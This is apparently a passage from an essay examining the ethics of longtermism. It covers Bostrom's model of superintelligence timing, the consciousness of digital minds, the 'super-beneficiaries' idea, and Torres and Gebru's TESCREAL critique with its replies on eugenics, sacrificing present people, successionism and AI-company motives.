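| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years |

The yearly fall is relative to the current risk, so a 10% fall takes a 50% risk to 45%. Long waits make sense only when research moves at a moderate pace or the risk starts out very high. Otherwise, slow research reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths during the wait, while fast research makes a short wait enough.

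Caring less about distant years favours launching superintelligence later, because it reduces the value of living for centuries. But if life after superintelligence would be sufficiently better, the same impatience can favour launching sooner. Aversion to gambling with one's life favours waiting. Giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

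The most important refinement is to divide the wait into two phases, before and after anyone has built a system that could become superintelligent. In the first phase, researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, they can test the system itself and use it to help with safety work, so Bostrom expects rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. A pause is therefore most useful once the system exists. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then wait months or a few years before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He also lists ways that a pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

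In replies to readers online, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. He treats it as one view in a "moral parliament," where several ethical views each have some influence. His paper leaves out future generations and digital minds, and he says that it doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

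In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the disclaimer a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom make a case for rushing ahead and then, when critics object, say that he was only exploring one perspective. Häggström also complains that the model measures people's wellbeing but largely leaves out their preferences. He thinks most people would be appalled to be asked what risk of human extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom's paper also doesn't mention consent, although Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

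Bostrom addresses some of the same issues in his replies to other readers. He says people's preferences include concern for their children, which favours waiting, and concern for their parents, which favours speed. On who should decide, he compares the paper to advice for a patient, who still makes the final decision. He concedes that people may well quote the paper carelessly. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

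That last reply is true, but future generations can count for something without counting equally, and even a little concern for them changes the model's advice a great deal. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the living do best by launching after nine years, at a risk of 19%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

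Bostrom's model has a second problem. He notes that the risk in it can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Under the model, a 96% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 96% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, and both are acceptable. Hardly anyone would accept the second, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out much of what people care about, even if they care only about the living.

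### Would digital people be conscious?

On the total view, digital people add to the value of the future only if their lives contain wellbeing, and on most accounts that requires consciousness. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. They defend the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The principle rules out discrimination against conscious machines, but it doesn't show that any machine is conscious.

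The best-known argument that a digital person could be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Your behaviour never changes, so you go on reporting that colours look vivid and that pain hurts. If silicon can't support consciousness, either your experience vanishes suddenly when a single neuron is replaced, or it fades while you sincerely insist that nothing has happened. Both seem unlikely, so the silicon brain is probably conscious.

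Sceptics doubt that copying what a brain does is enough to produce consciousness. John Searle observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and thought that a simulated mind need not be a mind either. According to integrated information theory, a prominent scientific theory of consciousness, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and a conventional computer has the wrong structure whatever program it runs. On this theory, a perfect emulation of your brain on such a computer would have almost no experience, although special hardware wired like a brain might have plenty. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that consciousness may depend on being alive, particularly on the processes by which living cells maintain themselves.

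It's hard to see what experiment could show whether digital people would be conscious, because a faithful emulation would say that it was conscious either way. The doubt seems to matter little in an expected value calculation, since a one-in-ten chance of consciousness only reduces 10^58 lives to 10^57. But it matters a great deal for what a civilisation should do, because if the sceptics are right and everyone moves into computers, no conscious people will be left, even though the emulations will still say that they are conscious.

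Some theories of wellbeing imply that a digital mind could have wellbeing without any experience at all. They hold that your life goes well when you get what you want, and that wanting something is a matter of how you behave. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone could then design a mind whose only desire is for a certain red button to be pressed at least once. Many people will take that as a reason to reject such theories.

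### Counting copies

Even if emulations are conscious, it isn't obvious how to count them. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person, or might be the same person running in two places. The total view counts the copy if it adds wellbeing, which it clearly does once its experiences differ from the original's. But if a thousand computers run the same happy afternoon in perfect step, that could count as a thousand happy afternoons or only one. Bostrom argued in 2006 that duplicate brains do have separate experiences. The figure of 10^58 doesn't depend on this, since a civilisation need not fill its computers with identical lives.

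The speed at which digital minds run doesn't change the figure either. A mind that runs a thousand times faster has a thousand years of experience in one year, but it uses a thousand times as much computation per second, so the same total computation supports the same number of lives.

The number of lives may be a poor measure of their value, though. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries," which get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. One reason is that they would need little energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Designers could also remove the boredom and hunger that limit human pleasure, and might make pleasure more intense than ours. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single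 meal adds nearly as many, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, an imbalance that designers wouldn't have to keep.

If super-beneficiaries existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. On the total view, this is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might also find it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because 0.01% of a settled universe is far more than they have now. Keeping the bargain would be harder, because the super-beneficiaries would outnumber and outpace the humans.

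### Would the future be good?

Every feature that would let digital minds flourish would also let them suffer. Someone who can run a trillion happy minds can also make them miserable, and their pain could exceed ours by as much as their pleasure could. Shulman and Bostrom describe how this might happen without malice. If owners treat digital minds like today's software, they will delete old versions and replace them with more productive ones, so enormous numbers of minds might live very briefly. Competition would select for minds that earn money, whether or not they enjoyed their work.

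A small chance of a very bad future can cancel out a large chance of a good one. If the future has a 90% chance of containing 10^58 good lives and a 10% chance of containing as many bad lives, each nine times as bad as a good life is good, its expected value is zero.

Many people also think that preventing misery is more important than creating happiness. On some person-affecting views, we have strong reasons not to create people whose lives would be terrible, but no reason to create people with wonderful lives. A vast future could then involve huge harm, with no benefit to offset it. Other versions require the future to contain at least as much happiness as suffering overall, which would give us a reason to create happy minds.

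There are two good replies to this pessimism. First, few people want suffering for its own sake, while almost everyone wants happiness for themselves and those they love, so a rich civilisation is more likely to aim at good lives than bad ones. Second, human extinction might not prevent the suffering, because a hostile AI that wiped out humanity and spread through space might create suffering minds of its own.

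A future can also fall far short of its potential without being terrible. In the essay series *Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill argues that longtermists should pay more attention to how good the future will be if we survive. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but a typical future in which it survives achieves only 10% of the value it could have. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Eliminating extinction risk would raise the expected value to 10%, while making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would raise it to 80%.

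MacAskill takes a figure as low as 10% seriously, even for a world without poverty or disease, because a civilisation could get most things right and still lose most of the value through a single mistake. It might mistreat its digital minds, for instance, or fill its computers with programs that feel nothing. Optimists can answer that people will become wiser with time, or that groups with different values will trade so that each gets most of what it wants.

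The calculation shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how much of that improvement anyone can bring about. People broadly agree that extinction would be bad, and can work on preventing pandemics without first settling what an ideal society looks like. Improving the far future requires a view about what would make it better, and some way to make the improvement last. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could make institutions and values last. If so, the people who shape those institutions this century could matter as much as those who prevent extinction, and could do as much harm if their values are wrong.

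## Why do Torres and Gebru call this vision dangerous, and how strong is their case?

The philosopher Émile P. Torres used to belong to the movement they now criticise. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres says they were an active member from 2009 to 2019 and cites a survey that ranks them sixth among the most prolific writers on existential risk. In 2021, Torres published essays in *Current Affairs* and *Aeon* arguing that longtermism is dangerous because people who expect an astronomically valuable future can use it to excuse present harm.

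Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's research on AI ethics until 2020 and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She and Torres concluded that seven overlapping ideologies explain much of why companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for these ideologies while working on a paper with Gebru. The word was already appearing in the press when Torres explained it in a 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

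| Letters | Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to escape ageing and other biological limits, and eventually become posthuman |
| E | Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespan should grow without limit, helped by free markets |
| S | Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon change the world faster than anyone can follow |
| C | Cosmism | Posthumans should spread through space and re-engineer it |
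| R | Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should |
| EA | Effective Altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible |
| L | Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

Torres thinks the seven ideologies share a vision of superintelligent AI helping to create posthumans, who then settle the universe. A posthuman is a biological or digital being that humans become or create, with capacities far beyond those of humans. The Truthdig article compares Bostrom's 10^58 digital people with the 1.3 billion people living in poverty today, and argues that such comparisons are why longtermists put the far future first.

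### The eugenics charge

Gebru and Torres published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They trace the drive to build AGI back to twentieth-century eugenics in Britain and America. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they distinguish two waves. In the first, followers of the Victorian scientist Francis Galton tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. In the second, from the 1990s, genetic engineering let people imagine improving humans within a single generation. Gebru and Torres regard transhumanism as part of this second wave. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

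Gebru and Torres argue that the old attitudes survive in the movement:

- In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropians' mailing list an email that used a racial slur and said that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email, but Torres objects that he never withdrew the claim about intelligence.
- Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes "dysgenic pressures," the worry that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. The paper adds that evolution is too slow for this to matter before other developments overtake it.
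- The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system for people. As Globaia recounts in a guide to the *First Monday* paper, a former effective altruist, Carla Zoe Cremer, revealed that people could earn points only for an IQ above 120, and that someone with an IQ of 100 would lose them.

This is evidence about attitudes among some prominent members, but it doesn't refute the argument from future lives, because where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Statisticians still use regression, which Galton also introduced. Bostrom's multiplication doesn't depend on race or intelligence, and you can care about people in a million years while rejecting everything Huxley thought about breeding. The history is more relevant to who should be trusted to design posthumans, since people who rank one another by IQ might well build their prejudices into the minds they create.

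The paper also describes harms to people alive now. Large AI systems use a lot of energy, and companies train them on datasets too big for anyone to document properly. Gebru and Torres say that marginalised groups suffer most from the resulting pollution and unsafe outputs. Companies that talk about saving humanity from AGI can present themselves as safety organisations and avoid answering for the harm their products already do.

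Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems with defined tasks, because nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. This advice doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. A company can test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons, but it can't test uses that nobody has thought of.

### One worldview or seven?

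Brennan makes the most detailed objection to the acronym in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, but grants that it can help outsiders see assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share. For example, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Rationalist website LessWrong, wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it would cause deaths. Yet both believe that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars.

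But Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the ideas as if they accepted all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh make a related objection from the left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They think the TESCREAL label works by association, much as conspiracy theories do, and that using it dismisses a long tradition of socialists and feminists who hoped technology would free people from drudgery and disease.

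Torres answers that the label refers to the dominant worldview in Silicon Valley and the history that produced it. On this account, a TESCREAList is someone who accepts that worldview. This is a reasonable way to use the term, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* cites Torres's observation that effective altruists and the "effective accelerationists" who want faster AI progress picture much the same future. But the Truthdig article also defines a TESCREAList as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. Under that definition, someone who reads LessWrong and donates to buy bednets would qualify, regardless of their views on vast digital populations.

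Brennan also turns the charge of utopianism against Torres, who wrote in 2021 that we might need "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation." Stopping all innovation would be a drastic sacrifice too, since poor and disabled people depend on new technology more than most. This is a good objection to Torres's programme, but it doesn't show that Bostrom's is safe.

### Would it justify sacrificing people alive today?

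According to Torres, longtermists must think that the worst thing about an AI catastrophe would be the trillions of people never born, not the eight billion deaths. On that view, it could be right to neglect or harm people now to protect the future. Torres asks what would be "off the table" if the end is a paradise of astronomical value.

Bostrom's arithmetic does imply that mass killing could be justified, if nothing else limits what we may do. On his 2013 figures, a minute cut in extinction risk is worth a hundred million lives, so killing 50 million people to achieve it would be right if all that mattered was maximising expected value. Bostrom doesn't recommend this. But he once wrote that a disaster from which civilisation could recover might be a "giant massacre for man" and yet a "small misstep for mankind," and Gebru and Torres quote the line against him.

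Brennan replies that moral philosophers invent repugnant cases to test their principles, and hardly ever act on them. Effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train," which means refusing to follow an argument once its conclusions become monstrous. Most people who work on AI risk expect dangerous AI within decades, so they aren't acting on a one-in-a-billion chance. And calling it sinister to care about people who don't exist yet would also condemn much of the case for limiting climate change.

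Yudkowsky is the hardest case for this defence. He supports a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing advanced AI, even if they have nuclear weapons. Brennan points out that governments have weighed risks like this since 1945, and that the moratorium Torres wants would also need enforcing. Someone could favour the treaty purely to protect people alive today. But when asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that enough people should survive to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday." He set the limit by what the species needs to recover, which is the kind of reasoning Torres fears.

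A more ordinary danger is that people alive today will be neglected. Brennan says that large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between present and future people, partly because the best opportunities to help the future may run out. But on Greaves and MacAskill's highest estimate of future lives, $100 spent on AI safety does 40 trillion times as much good as $100 spent on bednets. Diminishing returns seem unlikely to close a gap that size. Funders who still buy bednets are sensibly departing from the argument, because they either don't believe the estimate or don't let it decide everything.

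Longtermists can avoid the worst conclusions by adding a rule against killing innocent people, no matter how much good it would do. But they would then have to give up the idea that we should always do whatever has the highest expected value, and Bostrom's argument relies on that idea to get from the vast number of possible future people to what we should prioritize.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe?

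Torres says that "existential risk" essentially means anything that would stop us from creating a posthuman utopia. This is too strong as a definition of the whole term, because an asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody had ever wanted to leave Earth. But Bostrom also includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and his 2013 paper counts a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Most people would be surprised that, by this definition, our descendants would have suffered an existential catastrophe if they lived happily on Earth for a billion years with today's technology.

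The definition matters a great deal for AI policy. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Torres criticises the Rationalist writer Scott Alexander for arguing that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave." Someone who is content with human life as it is may not see a permanent "childhood" as a disaster.

This vision can also make human extinction look less serious. Bostrom's original definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life," which includes AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Bostrom's institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk," the risk to intelligent life of any kind, from "hx-risk," the risk to humans. If humanity died out and blissful AIs inherited the universe, that would be a disaster for humans but hardly one for intelligent life as a whole.

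Carla Zoe Cremer, who exposed the scoring system, and Luke Kemp, both existential risk researchers, at Oxford and Cambridge, had criticised the definition on different grounds in *Democratising Risk* (2021). What they call the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, has shaped the field. Few people hold all three views, so Cremer and Kemp think it wrong for a small group to build them into the study of risks that everyone faces. They would separate the study of how humanity might die out from the question of which future is best.

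This seems to me the criticism that Bostrom's defenders should find hardest to dismiss.

It doesn't depend on claims about anyone's motives or ancestry, and accepting it would have few practical drawbacks, because people who disagree about posthumans can still work together to prevent pandemics. Its limit is that governments must still decide how much to spend on preventing extinction, which requires some view of how bad extinction would be.

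### Would posthumans replace humanity?

Some people openly welcome the replacement of humans by AI. When asked about AI causing human extinction, the computer scientist Rich Sutton said that if humans were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK," according to AI Frontiers. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because it will be fitter to survive. These figures are his own estimates, not survey results.

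Torres thinks the problem goes much wider than people who want AIs to displace us. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) distinguishes this group from people who want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist" if they expect biological humans to disappear. Others hope that humans and posthumans will live side by side, but Torres considers this implausible because we would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources they wanted.

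In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader." A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (2026), Torres takes the post as a sign that Musk now seems to favour replacing humans, and notes the irony that he once fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page because Page said something similar. Musk's post gives humans a humble role, but he didn't say what should happen to them afterwards. When an interviewer asked Peter Thiel, another investor, whether the human race should survive, he hesitated at length before answering yes, as Torres recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025).

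"Extinction" covers very different events here. An AI could kill all eight billion people, or everyone could freely choose to upload, in which case, if the process works, the biological species ends but nobody dies. You might still regret the second outcome, or doubt that the choice would stay free once employers preferred digital workers, but it isn't mass murder. Calling both views pro-extinctionist makes them sound closer than they are.

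Torres's argument about resources is strongest on the total view, on which resources should go to whoever can get the most wellbeing from the same energy. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which leaves humans 0.01% of resources, depends on giving other moral views some weight. AI Frontiers compares it to keeping humans in a terrarium, and says that utilitarians forced to choose would probably pick the AIs, as some surely would. But whether posthumans would be ruthless maximisers depends on their values, and Torres gives little reason to think that none of them would care about the species that made them.

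Torres's December 2026 article raises a more immediate worry. Anthropic studies whether its AI models might have welfare, and Torres fears that utilitarians in AI companies will persuade governments to give such models moral standing. If there were enough AIs, their interests could then outweigh human needs. For example, a trillion AIs that each counted for only a hundredth as much as a person would together count as much as ten billion people, which is more than are alive today.

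Torres believes that today's AI models almost certainly feel nothing, so any sacrifice for their sake would be wasted. But if some digital minds are conscious, ignoring them could be a terrible wrong. The danger comes mainly from adding up everyone's welfare and choosing whatever produces the largest total. A government could forbid cruelty to AIs and still guarantee people food, homes and a vote.

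### Does the vision drive AI companies?

Torres has come to put more weight on ideology and less on profit as a motive for building AI. In the Truthdig article, Torres accepted that profit motivated Microsoft and Google but described the ideologies as equally important. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres writes that the founders of the AI companies set out to realise the vision, not to make money, and that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

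There is good evidence of a connection. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk, was an early investor in DeepMind. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has written that "galaxies are indeed at risk," and signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for uploading. Musk, another founder of OpenAI, shared Bostrom's 2003 paper with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written," although that was in 2022, seven years after OpenAI began. Smith (2026) also says in *The problem(s) with utilitarianism* that effective altruists' discussions influenced many people who went on to work at AI companies, especially Anthropic.

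Other claims rest on interpretation. Demis Hassabis has often said that DeepMind's idea was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Torres takes "everything else" to mean becoming digital posthumans and conquering the cosmos, but it could just as well mean curing diseases. Torres also says that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promises people the option of going fully digital within three to eight years. But the passage Torres quotes elsewhere says only that uploads "might someday" help humanity transcend its physical limits, and that they carry risks. AI Frontiers points to friendships and marriages between Anthropic's leaders and prominent effective altruists, but these ties don't show why Anthropic's leaders build AI.

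Bostrom's 2003 argument is also an odd justification for a race to build AI, since it implies that even a delay of millions of years is worth accepting for a modest gain in safety. It could still have encouraged a race indirectly, because someone who believes that the whole future depends on AI has a strong reason to want it developed safely, and may conclude that they are the safest person to do it. In a 2015 email to Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

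The people with most reason to hurry are those who hope that AI will arrive in time to save their own lives, a transhumanist hope that requires no concern for anyone in the far future. Altman has given $180 million to a company that tries to extend human life. Someone who cares mainly about the 10^58 possible future lives can wait, so grouping both under the acronym TESCREAL hides a disagreement about how fast to build AI.
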